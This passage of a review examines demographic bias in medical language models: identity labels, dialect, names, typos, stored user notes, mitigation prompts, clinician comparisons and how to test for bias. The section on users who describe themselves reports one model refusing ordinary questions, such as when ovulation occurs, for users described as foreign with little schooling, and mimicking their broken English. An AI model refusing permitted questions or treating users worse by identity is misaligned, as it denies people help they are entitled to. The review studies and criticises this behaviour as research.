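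The prompt also included the answer without the persona, "Yes", and an instruction to re-evaluate it in light of the persona. This wording encourages a model to treat the persona as relevant, and the models did so. Bio-Medical-Llama's explanation was that high school graduates were more likely to lose their hair during chemotherapy, and GPT-4o's was that homeowners were less likely to take an overdose because their surroundings are stable. The experiment is good evidence that these models can produce medical reasons for irrelevant differences when prompted for them, but it doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

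### Removing the cue

The simplest remedy is to delete the patient's identity before the model reads the case. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted or generalised details such as race, occupation, housing and drug use in 302 questions about medical images, but only where the correct answer did not depend on them. Average accuracy changed by −1.3 to +0.3 points, depending on the model family.

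Removing these details did not make the models more accurate, but adding a label in the exam experiments usually lowered accuracy. One explanation is that the added labels did not fit the rest of the case, while details that a question's author chose to include did.

Deleting a patient's race or origin can also remove useful evidence. Wang and colleagues had another model identify answers that relied on either detail. Of 372 such answers, 69 were right with the detail and wrong without it. Some of these changes were probably random, but in other cases the detail may have helped the models, even though an expert could have answered correctly without it.

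Deleting identity details would do more harm in practice, because some of them should change the advice. A model that isn't told a patient is a woman can't suggest a pregnancy test. Testoni and Calixto add that identity is often implied. Software that deletes the word "gay" may leave in a mention of a man's husband, and removing every such hint would remove much of the patient's history.

### Instructions about identity

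A developer could instead leave the identity in the case and tell the model to ignore it. If the model followed this instruction completely, it would ignore relevant facts, just as if they had been deleted. If it followed the instruction only sometimes, the developer would have to test which facts it still used. Neither Testoni and Calixto nor Horiuchi and colleagues tried such an instruction.

An instruction about identity can also create a problem. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) tested the opposite kind of instruction, one that tells a model to pay attention to equity, as some guidance on medical AI recommends. They gave 47 models 500 questions from each of four medical question sets, adding either nothing or one of three kinds of sentence. The first kind was an instruction to consider equity,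 such as disparities that affect racial minorities and LGBTQ+ patients. The second was neutral medical advice, such as to avoid common diagnostic errors, and the third was nonsense.

Without an added sentence, 0.7% of the models' answers mentioned a demographic attribute that was not in the question. With the equity instruction, 33.1% did, and the rate rose in all 47 models. The rate stayed at 0.7% with the nonsense sentence, so the increase was not simply due to the presence of an extra instruction. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% across different wordings of the equity instruction.

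Most of these additions were harmless. About 91% were general remarks about a population, such as a disease being more common in some group, and did not describe the patient. But in some cases the model's answer also changed. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid and a normal blood test for inflammation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid, in the other three versions of the question. With the equity instruction, it discussed rates of disease in Black and Hispanic women, though the question gave no race, and changed its diagnosis to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

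Mardian and Liu report that an added attribute changed the answer in 2.4% of responses to the equity instruction, almost always to a wrong option. In 0.25% of responses, the model attributed an invented characteristic to this patient and changed its answer.

Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.4%. If all those answers had been right before and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have fallen by 2.4 points. Some of them may already have been wrong, or other answers may have become right. The models that marked the answers may also have been more likely to identify a demographic remark as the cause of an error when the final answer was wrong. The increase in unstated attributes is much better established than the number of errors it caused.

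A developer who uses this instruction to make advice fairer therefore gets some irrelevant text and slightly less accurate answers. Multiple-choice exams can't show whether the advice improves in other ways, for instance by prompting a doctor to ask whether a patient can afford a drug. A narrower instruction, such as to check whether the patient can pay for the treatment, might keep that benefit while leading the model to invent less, but it would need testing.

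### Reasoning step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model that has to connect the symptoms to a diagnosis may rely less on the patient's identity. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) reported that the prompting reduced differences between groups in decisions about pain treatment, though the eight models they studied are now well out of date.

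Horiuchi and colleagues found ten statistically significant differences between races or sexes with a basic prompt and none when they added "think step by step". Overall accuracy stayed the same. They suggest that the technique may reduce bias, but counting significant results is a poor way to compare prompts, because a gap can lose significance without disappearing. The odds ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 with the basic prompt and still ranged from 0.89 to 1.12 with step-by-step reasoning. A direct test would compare the sizes of the gaps under the two prompts.

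In the cultural experiment, some models lost less accuracy when asked to explain their answer in two or three sentences. When a case contained both an identity and a cultural detail, GPT-5.2 lost 2.7 points with an explanation and 6.2 when it gave only a letter. The smaller MedGemma model lost slightly more with an explanation (4.5 points) than without one (3.7). DeepSeek-R1 lost more than five points either way, perhaps because it reasons before answering whatever the prompt.

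Having a model write out its reasoning therefore does not reliably fix the problem. In Young and Matthews's pain experiment, too, the largest racial difference came from a model that wrote out its reasoning.

Asking a model to explain its answers makes them slower and more expensive, but a doctor can sometimes see from the explanation that the model relied on a patient's identity, and discount the answer. However, an explanation may leave out what influenced the model. In the drug-safety experiment, Liu and colleagues still found differences between personas after excluding every answer whose explanation mentioned the persona.

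### Asking repeatedly and taking a vote

Another remedy is to run the same question several times and use the most common answer. Horiuchi and colleagues found four significant differences with a method they call self-consistency, but they used a single prompt that told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. This is not the same as ten separate runs, because later attempts in one conversation can copy earlier ones.

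A majority vote across separate runs removes random variation but not a consistent effect of the identity label. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and a single run is right 85% of the time without the label and 80% of the time with it. If the majority of 11 runs decides the answer, accuracy rises to 99.7% without the label and 98.8% with it, which reduces the gap from five points to about one.

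Suppose that on a harder question, a single run is right 60% of the time without the label and 45% with it. The majority vote will be right about 75% of the time without the label but only 37% with it. Voting widens the gap from 15 points to nearly 40 because it favors the answer the model gives more often. A low temperature setting has the same effect.

Voting therefore helps most with questions the model already answers well, and can do harm when the label pushes the model towards the wrong option. It also makes every answer cost 11 times as much in this example. A hospital that pays for the extra runs might do better to send questions with split votes to a clinician than to let the majority decide. It would first have to check that the votes split when a label causes errors, because they mostly did not in GPT-4.1 mini.

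## Identity carried by names, writing style and what users say about themselves

Few people who ask a chatbot about a symptom describe themselves as "a Black patient" or "a low-income patient", but the model can infer their identity in other ways. Their account may show a name. They may write in a dialect, misspell words, sound anxious, or have mentioned a grandchild earlier in the conversation. Chatbots with a memory feature also save facts from past conversations and use them to tailor later answers.

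These cues can change medical advice, but the kind of cue often matters more than the group it points to. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether people with various symptoms should see a doctor. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 72% to 92%, depending on whether and how the prompt signalled who was asking. When the researchers used the same kind of cue for Black and White users, the answers were usually similar.

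### Earlier conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a model's advice depends on what a user has written before. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and followed each with new yes-or-no questions, including whether to seek medical attention for a symptom. The questions were identical for everyone, and a doctor had checked that the right medical advice did not depend on who was asking. The researchers knew each person's age, gender and ethnicity but did not tell the two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

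Llama 3's responses to Black and White users differed significantly on slightly under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. They recommended it less often to older users.

The differences were widespread but small. The average effects of ethnicity and gender on the yes-or-no questions were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds. If a model would otherwise say "yes" half the time, an increase of 0.1 raises the probability to

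1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = 52.5%.

Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect. They asked every question after each of thousands of conversations, so they could detect very small effects.

It is unclear what the models were reacting to. Some users may have stated their identity outright. The people who collected the conversations asked many participants to discuss their values or a controversial topic, and different groups may have chosen different subjects. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users could partly reflect where they lived.

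### Typos, tone and gendered wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written but kept the medical facts the same. They used 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and made nine altered versions of each, for example with typos, with more colourful language or with the patient's gender swapped. They recorded whether four models told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old.

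The table shows how often the advice about self-care changed, in percentage points above the noise floor. The last column includes only changes towards self-care.

| Change to the message | Any change | Towards self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (within chance) |
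| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Judged against clinicians' answers, some of the changes towards self-care were mistakes. The altered messages led the models to wrongly recommend self-care about 4 points more often than the noise floor. Typos did not significantly increase self-care advice, but they did lead the models to stop recommending that some patients see a clinician (1.9 points).

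The experiment is better evidence that the advice is unstable than that it shifts towards self-care. Unstable answers switch in both directions, and the main results include no matching count of patients moved towards more care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which suggests that some answers improved while others got worse. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they aimed to show that answers change, not that any particular alteration reliably pushes them in one direction.

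Llama 3 8B wrote the colourful messages, which were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals. So the large effect in the first row may come partly from details the rewriting added or blurred.

Women fared worse than men under most of the alterations. The models more often dropped a recommendation to see a clinician when the patient was a woman, including when she needed to see one. The researchers also removed all mention of gender, had each model guess it, and found gaps between the patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The guess could be influencing the advice, but a model may also guess "woman" more often for certain complaints, which may call for different advice.

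### Users who describe themselves

Users can also tell a chatbot about themselves directly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Alexei, who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars in his Russian village.

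Those two biographies differ in almost everything, so the researchers also wrote pairs that changed the person's schooling but kept the hobbies and most of the wording the same. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
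| American, little schooling | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell 26 points when the biography described the user as an Iranian with little schooling, far more than for either trait alone. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so having any biography in the prompt probably caused much of its loss. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed here, though it fell 2 to 3 points with other biographies of people with little schooling.

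The exact text of the biographies also mattered. With a different pair of biographies of Iranians with little schooling, Claude answered about 80% of questions correctly instead of 69%. A single biography cannot show how a model treats a whole group, and the 1999 films had the same problem because one actor represented every older Black woman.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across both sets of questions, it refused to answer 10.9% of the time for foreign users with little schooling, and 3.6% of the time without a biography. It refused to tell a Russian villager which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, giving the reason that the subject was unrelated to his interests, but it answered the question for other users. Some of its replies to less educated users mimicked broken English.

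Although this paper appeared at a conference in 2026, all three models are long out of date. The results show that a model can treat users this way, but they don't show that current models do.

More recent evidence suggests a milder problem. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese. They varied whether each question was formal or colloquial, and whether it used accurate medical terms or vaguer, less technical language. Colloquial phrasing did not affect how complete the answers were. Less technical language made them about 0.1 points less complete on a five-point scale, and slightly less useful for deciding what to do next. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

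Part of that gap may be reasonable, since someone who asks in technical terms may want more detail. But a patient who doesn't know the right word still needs to know when to see a doctor. Xu and colleagues also tried telling the models to adapt their wording to the user but keep the medical content the same. This made the answers of Claude and the Chinese model Qwen more informative overall, but made DeepSeek's slightly less informative.

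Misspellings also seem to matter less than vocabulary and organisation in writing tasks outside medicine. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on requests translated from Chinese into English of varying fluency. The models did not copy the spelling mistakes, but they gave worse answers to requests with poorer vocabulary or organisation.

### Answers that are harder to read

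Correct advice is little use to a patient who cannot understand it. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) compared the language of 42,000 answers from Llama 3 8B. They wrote 84 patient profiles, one for each combination of four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups, and had a model generate 500 questions for each profile. Each prompt began by stating the patient's profile, so the experiment tested explicit labels rather than subtle cues.

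On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, answers to intersex patients scored −3.5, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. By a related formula, a reader would need 24.6 years of schooling to follow the answers to intersex patients and 22.5 to follow those to men. Among ethnic groups, American Indians and Alaska Natives received the hardest answers to read in every medical category.

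These scores are so extreme that the measurement is doubtful. Both formulas use only average sentence length and average syllables per word. Solving them together gives an average sentence length of about 41 words for men and 44 for intersex patients, far longer than a chatbot normally writes. The software may have counted bulleted lists without full stops as single sentences. If so, the scores may partly measure how often the model used lists.

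An answer that repeats "American Indian or Alaska Native" also scores as harder to read than one that repeats "Asian", even if the advice is identical. Kondrup and Imouza have not yet evaluated the substance of the advice, so their experiment shows that the text differed but not that patients would understand it less well.

### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of signalling that a user is Black or White. They gave the model a stored note with the user's first name, a stored note stating the user's race, or an earlier conversation with a Black or White person. For the fourth, they translated the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked the translations. They sent 14.8 million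 prompts about health, law and salaries to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

They first measured how each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue, and then correlated those changes. If a model responded to the group itself, two cues for Black users should change the same answers in the same way, and cues for Black and White users should differ. The results were closer to the opposite:

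| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Dialect and other cues for Black users | 0.49 |

Most of the change therefore came from features that both groups' prompts shared, such as a stored note or a long earlier conversation.

The direction of the racial gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The eight included all three salary combinations, and must also have included at least two of the three for medical advice. A researcher who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

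Some of these reversals may be too small to matter to patients. A single list of names produced 888,000 medical prompts, and with that many, even a tiny gap is statistically clear. Names produced almost no racial gap. A finding that most cues agree on is not necessarily right, but the reversals show that one cue cannot support a general claim about how a model treats Black users.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, six of which Tonneau and colleagues had not tested. They compared groups by age, gender or ethnicity on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons for each cue. Only one comparison showed a significant difference when the cue was the user's name in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation). Nine did when the cue was a real earlier conversation,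 and 20 did when users stated their own age, gender or ethnicity.

The effect of a user's age on medical advice can depend on which cue conveys it. Kearney and colleagues found that older people's earlier conversations made models less likely to advise seeking care. Weeber and colleagues reused medical questions from that study and found that when users stated their age, models told older people to seek care over 10 percentage points more often than younger people. The two teams used different models, which may explain part of the contradiction, but Weeber and colleagues found no such increase with any of their other cues. Perhaps a model treats a stated age as something the user wants it to consider.

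### Why a name or a dialect never varies one attribute

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers were more likely to call back invented job applicants with names such as Emily than equally qualified ones with names such as Lakisha. Critics asked whether employers were reacting to race or to the social class that the names suggested. The same question arises when researchers use names to test language models.

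Choosing different names does not easily separate the effect of race from that of class. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found in 2017 that Americans are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. A researcher who picks such names to reduce the class difference therefore also weakens the racial signal. If the gap in advice then shrinks, the reason could be either the smaller class difference or the weaker racial signal.

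Some of the names that Tonneau and colleagues used also suggest age or family origin. One list of Black names includes Roosevelt, Bessie and Minnie, which suggest an older person. Another includes Mamadou and Fatou, which suggest a family from West Africa. The White names include Yitzchok, Shlomo and Seamus. Averaging over 50 names in each group reduces the influence of any one name, but not of a trait that many names share.

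The lists also differed in how clearly they signalled race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified between 9% and 36% of users with Black names as Black, depending on the list. It identified 99% when a note stated their race and under 2% from earlier conversations. If a test using names or conversations finds no racial gap, the reason may therefore be only that the model did not infer the user's race.

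Dialect changes a question's grammar, formality and reading level, and it can suggest a region or a class. When asked, OLMo never guessed that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. This suggests that wording can change advice without the model classifying the user by race, although a model's guess on request may not reveal everything that affects its answers.

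No White dialect can be compared with African American Vernacular English in a way that isolates race. The speech of White people in rural Alabama, for example, would also differ by region and perhaps by class. Tonneau and colleagues used standard English as the White version, so their dialect gap combines the effects of race and of writing in a nonstandard way.

Whether the model responded to race or to grammar matters little to someone who gets worse advice because of a dialect, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the problem and to anyone estimating its effect on Black users as a group. That effect depends on how many Black users write to chatbots in the dialect and how often, which an experiment with translated questions cannot measure.

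## Comparisons with clinicians and tests of products in use

A model whose advice changes with the patient's identity could still reduce bias in medicine if clinicians' advice changes more. Few researchers have given clinicians and models the same cases, and the comparisons so far are too weak to show whose advice changes more.

How models compare with clinicians also depends on which evidence about clinicians one uses. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Most of the gaps they found in models were probably smaller than that. But a gap in actual care can also reflect what patients ask for and which hospital they go to. Experiments in which clinicians answer written cases are a fairer comparison, and in most of them the patient's race made no difference on average either.

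### The same cases for clinicians and models

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, took 19 cases from earlier experiments on clinicians. They varied the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic status, and entered each version into ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Bard. One case came from the thrombolysis experiment of 2007, in which doctors had treated Black and white men about equally often. ChatGPT recommended the clot-dissolving drug for the white man but not for the Black man, the Hispanic man or any of the three women.

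This looks like a large bias, but the researchers saved only one response to each version. Suppose a model recommends the drug in half of its runs, whoever the patient is. The chance that all six versions get the same answer is

2 × 0.5⁶ = 3%,

so 97% of such tests would find a difference between patients. Even a model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time would seem to treat the six patients differently in 47% of tests.

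At least one difference was probably warranted. For severe acne, ChatGPT and Bard put the drug isotretinoin first for men but not for women. Clinicians had also chosen it more often for men (42.6%) than for women (24.0%). Isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so doctors have a reason to be more cautious with patients who could become pregnant.

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated the 2016 pain experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They gave the models the age, sex and year of training of each of the 222 original trainees, and asked the models to rate the same patients' pain and the same statements about race. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race. Gemini endorsed 24% of the false statements, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%.

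When the researchers pooled the answers from people and models, stronger false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients. They report that this link did not differ between people and models, but the trainees' answers had already shown it in 2016, so the pooled result is weak evidence about the models. In *All Too Human*, a press release from Rodman's hospital, Mitchell (2024) wrote that people and AI alike underrated Black patients' pain "across the board", but the article itself did not find that gap.

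A larger comparison appears to show that models are more easily swayed. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 36 medical students and four models the same cases, with the patient's gender swapped or removed in some versions and the writing style changed in others. They measured how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to another, using a statistic called mutual information. The students scored higher, and the researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than people.

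That conclusion is doubtful because mutual information is also low when someone nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended self-care. A model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer can score at most 0.10. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one answer in five scores about 0.18. The student would look more stable on this measure, even though only the student changed any answers.

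### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

Most experiments on models use a developer's programming interface, which can behave differently from the product that patients use. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer product in January 2026, days after its launch. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

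The physicians who set the answer key accepted a single level as correct in half the cases and two adjacent levels in the other half. The table shows the effects of race and sex.

| Comparison | Outcome | Rates | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and patients of unstated race | Advice not urgent enough, clear cases | 17.0% and 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Women and men | Advice not urgent enough, clear cases | 17.0% and 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
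| Black patients and patients of unstated race | Shift in urgency, borderline cases | 7.1% and 9.6% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Women and men | Shift in urgency, borderline cases | 9.2% and 7.5% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

None of these differences was significant, but the test could have missed important ones. For clear cases, the data are compatible with anything from 8 points fewer dangerous errors for Black patients to 14 points more. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe the product as resistant to the biases found in other models, which their data can't show.

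The test was weaker than it might appear from its 960 responses. The comparisons for clear cases used only the 224 responses to patients who needed to see a doctor within 48 hours or go to the emergency department. Of these, 35 recommended care that was not urgent enough, and 33 of the 35 concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, so the patient's race could hardly make the advice for that case worse.

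A more alarming comparison among the article's examples comes from the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, where the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight responses about Black patients and one of eight about other patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 28% of the time, so the case is worth running a few hundred more times.

According to the article's supplement, the prompts included the word "Black" for Black patients but did not mention race for patients who were supposed to be white. Any effect would therefore have combined the effect of the patient's race with the effect of mentioning race at all.

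The required format affects such results too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer. When patients described the same facts in ordinary prose and the models replied freely, the figure was 50%. The replies in that 50% all told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency.

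In a separate check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without laboratory results, using all 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the message included a friend's or relative's opinion. Such an opinion was also the only factor with a significant effect on ChatGPT Health, raising the rate of shifts in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%.

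The January version of ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so test results from that version are a poor guide to what the product does now.

### Results from real patients

There seems to be little published evidence on how medical chatbots in live use perform for different groups of patients. Early clinical studies are often too small to help. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds and corrected or added to at most six. Breaking those six down by race or sex would reveal almost nothing about bias.

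*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* has a more useful sample. It compares the accuracy of nurses, ChatGPT 4o and xAI's Grok 3 in assigning urgency to 1,505 children:

| Who assigned the urgency | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| Grok 3 | 47.3% | 46.8% |

For ChatGPT, the published counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.7 to +3.9 percentage points for the gap in accuracy between girls and boys, so a large difference is unlikely. However, the comparison used different children rather than the same cases with only the sex changed. If the girls' cases were easier, equal accuracy could conceal worse performance for girls. ChatGPT could also be equally accurate for both sexes while underestimating urgency for girls and overestimating it for boys.

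A company's chat logs would have similar problems. People from different groups ask about different complaints, many never state their race, and the company rarely learns what was wrong with them. Logs could show that Black users are more often told to stay at home, but not whether the same message from a white user would have received a different answer.

### One model and many doctors

Even if a model and the average doctor were equally biased, a widely used model would affect more patients because it advises so many people. According to TechBriefly's *chatgpt health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026), OpenAI reported in early 2026 that about 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions. If 1% of them described something urgent, and a demographic cue changed the advice for 1% of those, 4,000 people a day would get different advice.

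Doctors' biases can partly cancel out across a population. Imagine 1,000 doctors with equal numbers of patients, whose racial gaps average zero but vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some favour white patients and some favour Black patients. The average gap across all of them would typically be about

10 / √1000 = 0.3 points.

If one model with a 10-point gap replaced all the doctors, every patient would face the same gap in the same direction. Patients of the most biased doctors might be better off, but one group as a whole would be worse off.

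Real doctors are not that independent, since they share textbooks, teachers and stereotypes. A bias they share does not cancel out, however many doctors there are. In the experiments on heart disease, for example, the patient's sex affected decisions fairly consistently.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two advisers are each wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

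P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two sources of advice are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always err together. A patient who asks a chatbot and then sees a doctor who consults the same model may get nearly the same opinion twice.

Switching to another company's model may or may not help, because models share some tendencies but not all. In the eating disorder experiment, ten models from five companies shared a tendency to diagnose depression in ambiguous cases about Black patients. The four models in the MedPerturb comparison were unanimous about 14 points more often than the three students who read each case, but the difference was not significant. In the pain experiment, however, the models disagreed widely about the opioid dose for the same white man.

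One advantage of a single model is that its developer can correct a known bias for everyone at once, while changing the habits of a million doctors takes decades. But an update can also introduce an error. In 2023, GPT-4 consistently advised sending a certain patient with chest pain to the emergency department. By May 2024, when researchers repeated the question, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

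### Whether clinicians correct the advice

When a clinician stands between the model and the patient, the effect of a biased model depends on how often the clinician follows it. If clinicians adopt the advice in a share a of cases, whoever the patient is, then

final gap = (1 − a) × clinicians' own gap + a × model's gap.

Suppose clinicians follow a model's advice 60% of the time. If the model has a 10-point gap and the clinicians have none of their own, their decisions end up with a 6-point gap. If the model has a 2-point gap and the clinicians start with a 12-point gap, their decisions also end up with a 6-point gap, but this is half the gap they had without the model.

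Some clinicians adopt a model's bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to call the police for a man in crisis. Without AI, clinicians were not significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. The man's race or religion skewed participants' decisions when a biased system recommended an action, but not when it only described the case. The wording of the advice may therefore matter as much as the model that produces it.

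Explanations do not necessarily help clinicians catch biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Clinicians can also create a gap by following unbiased advice more often for one group than another. Suppose a model recommends treatment for everyone, and doctors without it would treat half of each group. If they follow the advice for 80% of white patients and 60% of Black patients, and otherwise decide as before, they will treat 90% of white patients and 80% of Black patients. Using the model would create a gap of 10 percentage points, even though an audit of its advice would show no difference between the groups.

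In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a film of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. The advice for two questions was a prepared text, the same for both patients, while for the other two the physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

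| Patient | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The gains were almost identical (P = 0.88 for the difference), and Goh and colleagues conclude that AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. But 25 physicians in each group are too few to establish that. The article gives no confidence interval for the difference between the gains. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 of a question, a plausible guess, the standard error would be

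0.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.23 of a question,

or nearly 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −12 to +11 points, wide enough to include the 10-point gap in the invented example. On any single question, the two groups would have had to differ by about 28 points to reach significance.

The physicians did better from the start when the patient was a Black woman, the reverse of what an earlier experiment with the same case had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them by video. The design can't separate the effects of race, sex and the particular actors.

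The experiment doesn't test whether physicians would resist biased advice, because GPT-4's advice on the prepared questions was the same for both patients, and the researchers had found no sign that it varied with race or gender. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The prepared text may also have helped because it described a subtle abnormality in the heart tracing that some physicians had missed.

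Still, these physicians were willing to change their minds. By contrast, Rodman says clinicians in his team's research accept a model's advice when it confirms what they already think and tend to ignore it when it is better than their own answer. If that is common, a model with the same bias as a doctor would make the doctor more confident, and an unbiased model would do little to correct the bias.

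## How to design a test of a medical language model

Running a test on a language model is cheap. Young and Matthews paid commercial services $14.68 for about 37,000 of the responses in their pain experiment. Writing good cases and interpreting the answers take far more effort, and most disputes over earlier experiments concern those two steps.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot is less likely to send Black patients to the emergency department than white patients with the same symptoms.

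### Choosing the decision

The hospital should first decide whether race is relevant, irrelevant or contested for this decision, and record its answer before it sees any results, because someone who has already found a gap can usually think of a medical reason for it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep a register for this purpose in *Instability Floors*. It lists the combinations of attribute and task for which a clinician could defend a difference, and the direction of that difference. The researchers exclude those combinations from any claim of bias.

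The question must also be clear. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, and repeated everything ten times. Two runs of the same case disagreed 2.2% of the time about moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% of the time about whether to be cautious with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for caution, so some of that variation may come from a vague question. The hospital should ask whether the patient needs to go to an emergency department today, rather than whether the symptoms are "concerning".

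### Writing the versions

Each case then needs several versions. For a patient with chest pain, they might begin like this:

| Version | Opening words | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A 58-year-old man | Advice when nobody mentions race |
| Stated race | A 58-year-old Black man; a 58-year-old white man | The racial gap |
| Name | Jamal Washington, 58; Todd Walsh, 58 | Whether the gap depends on the wording |
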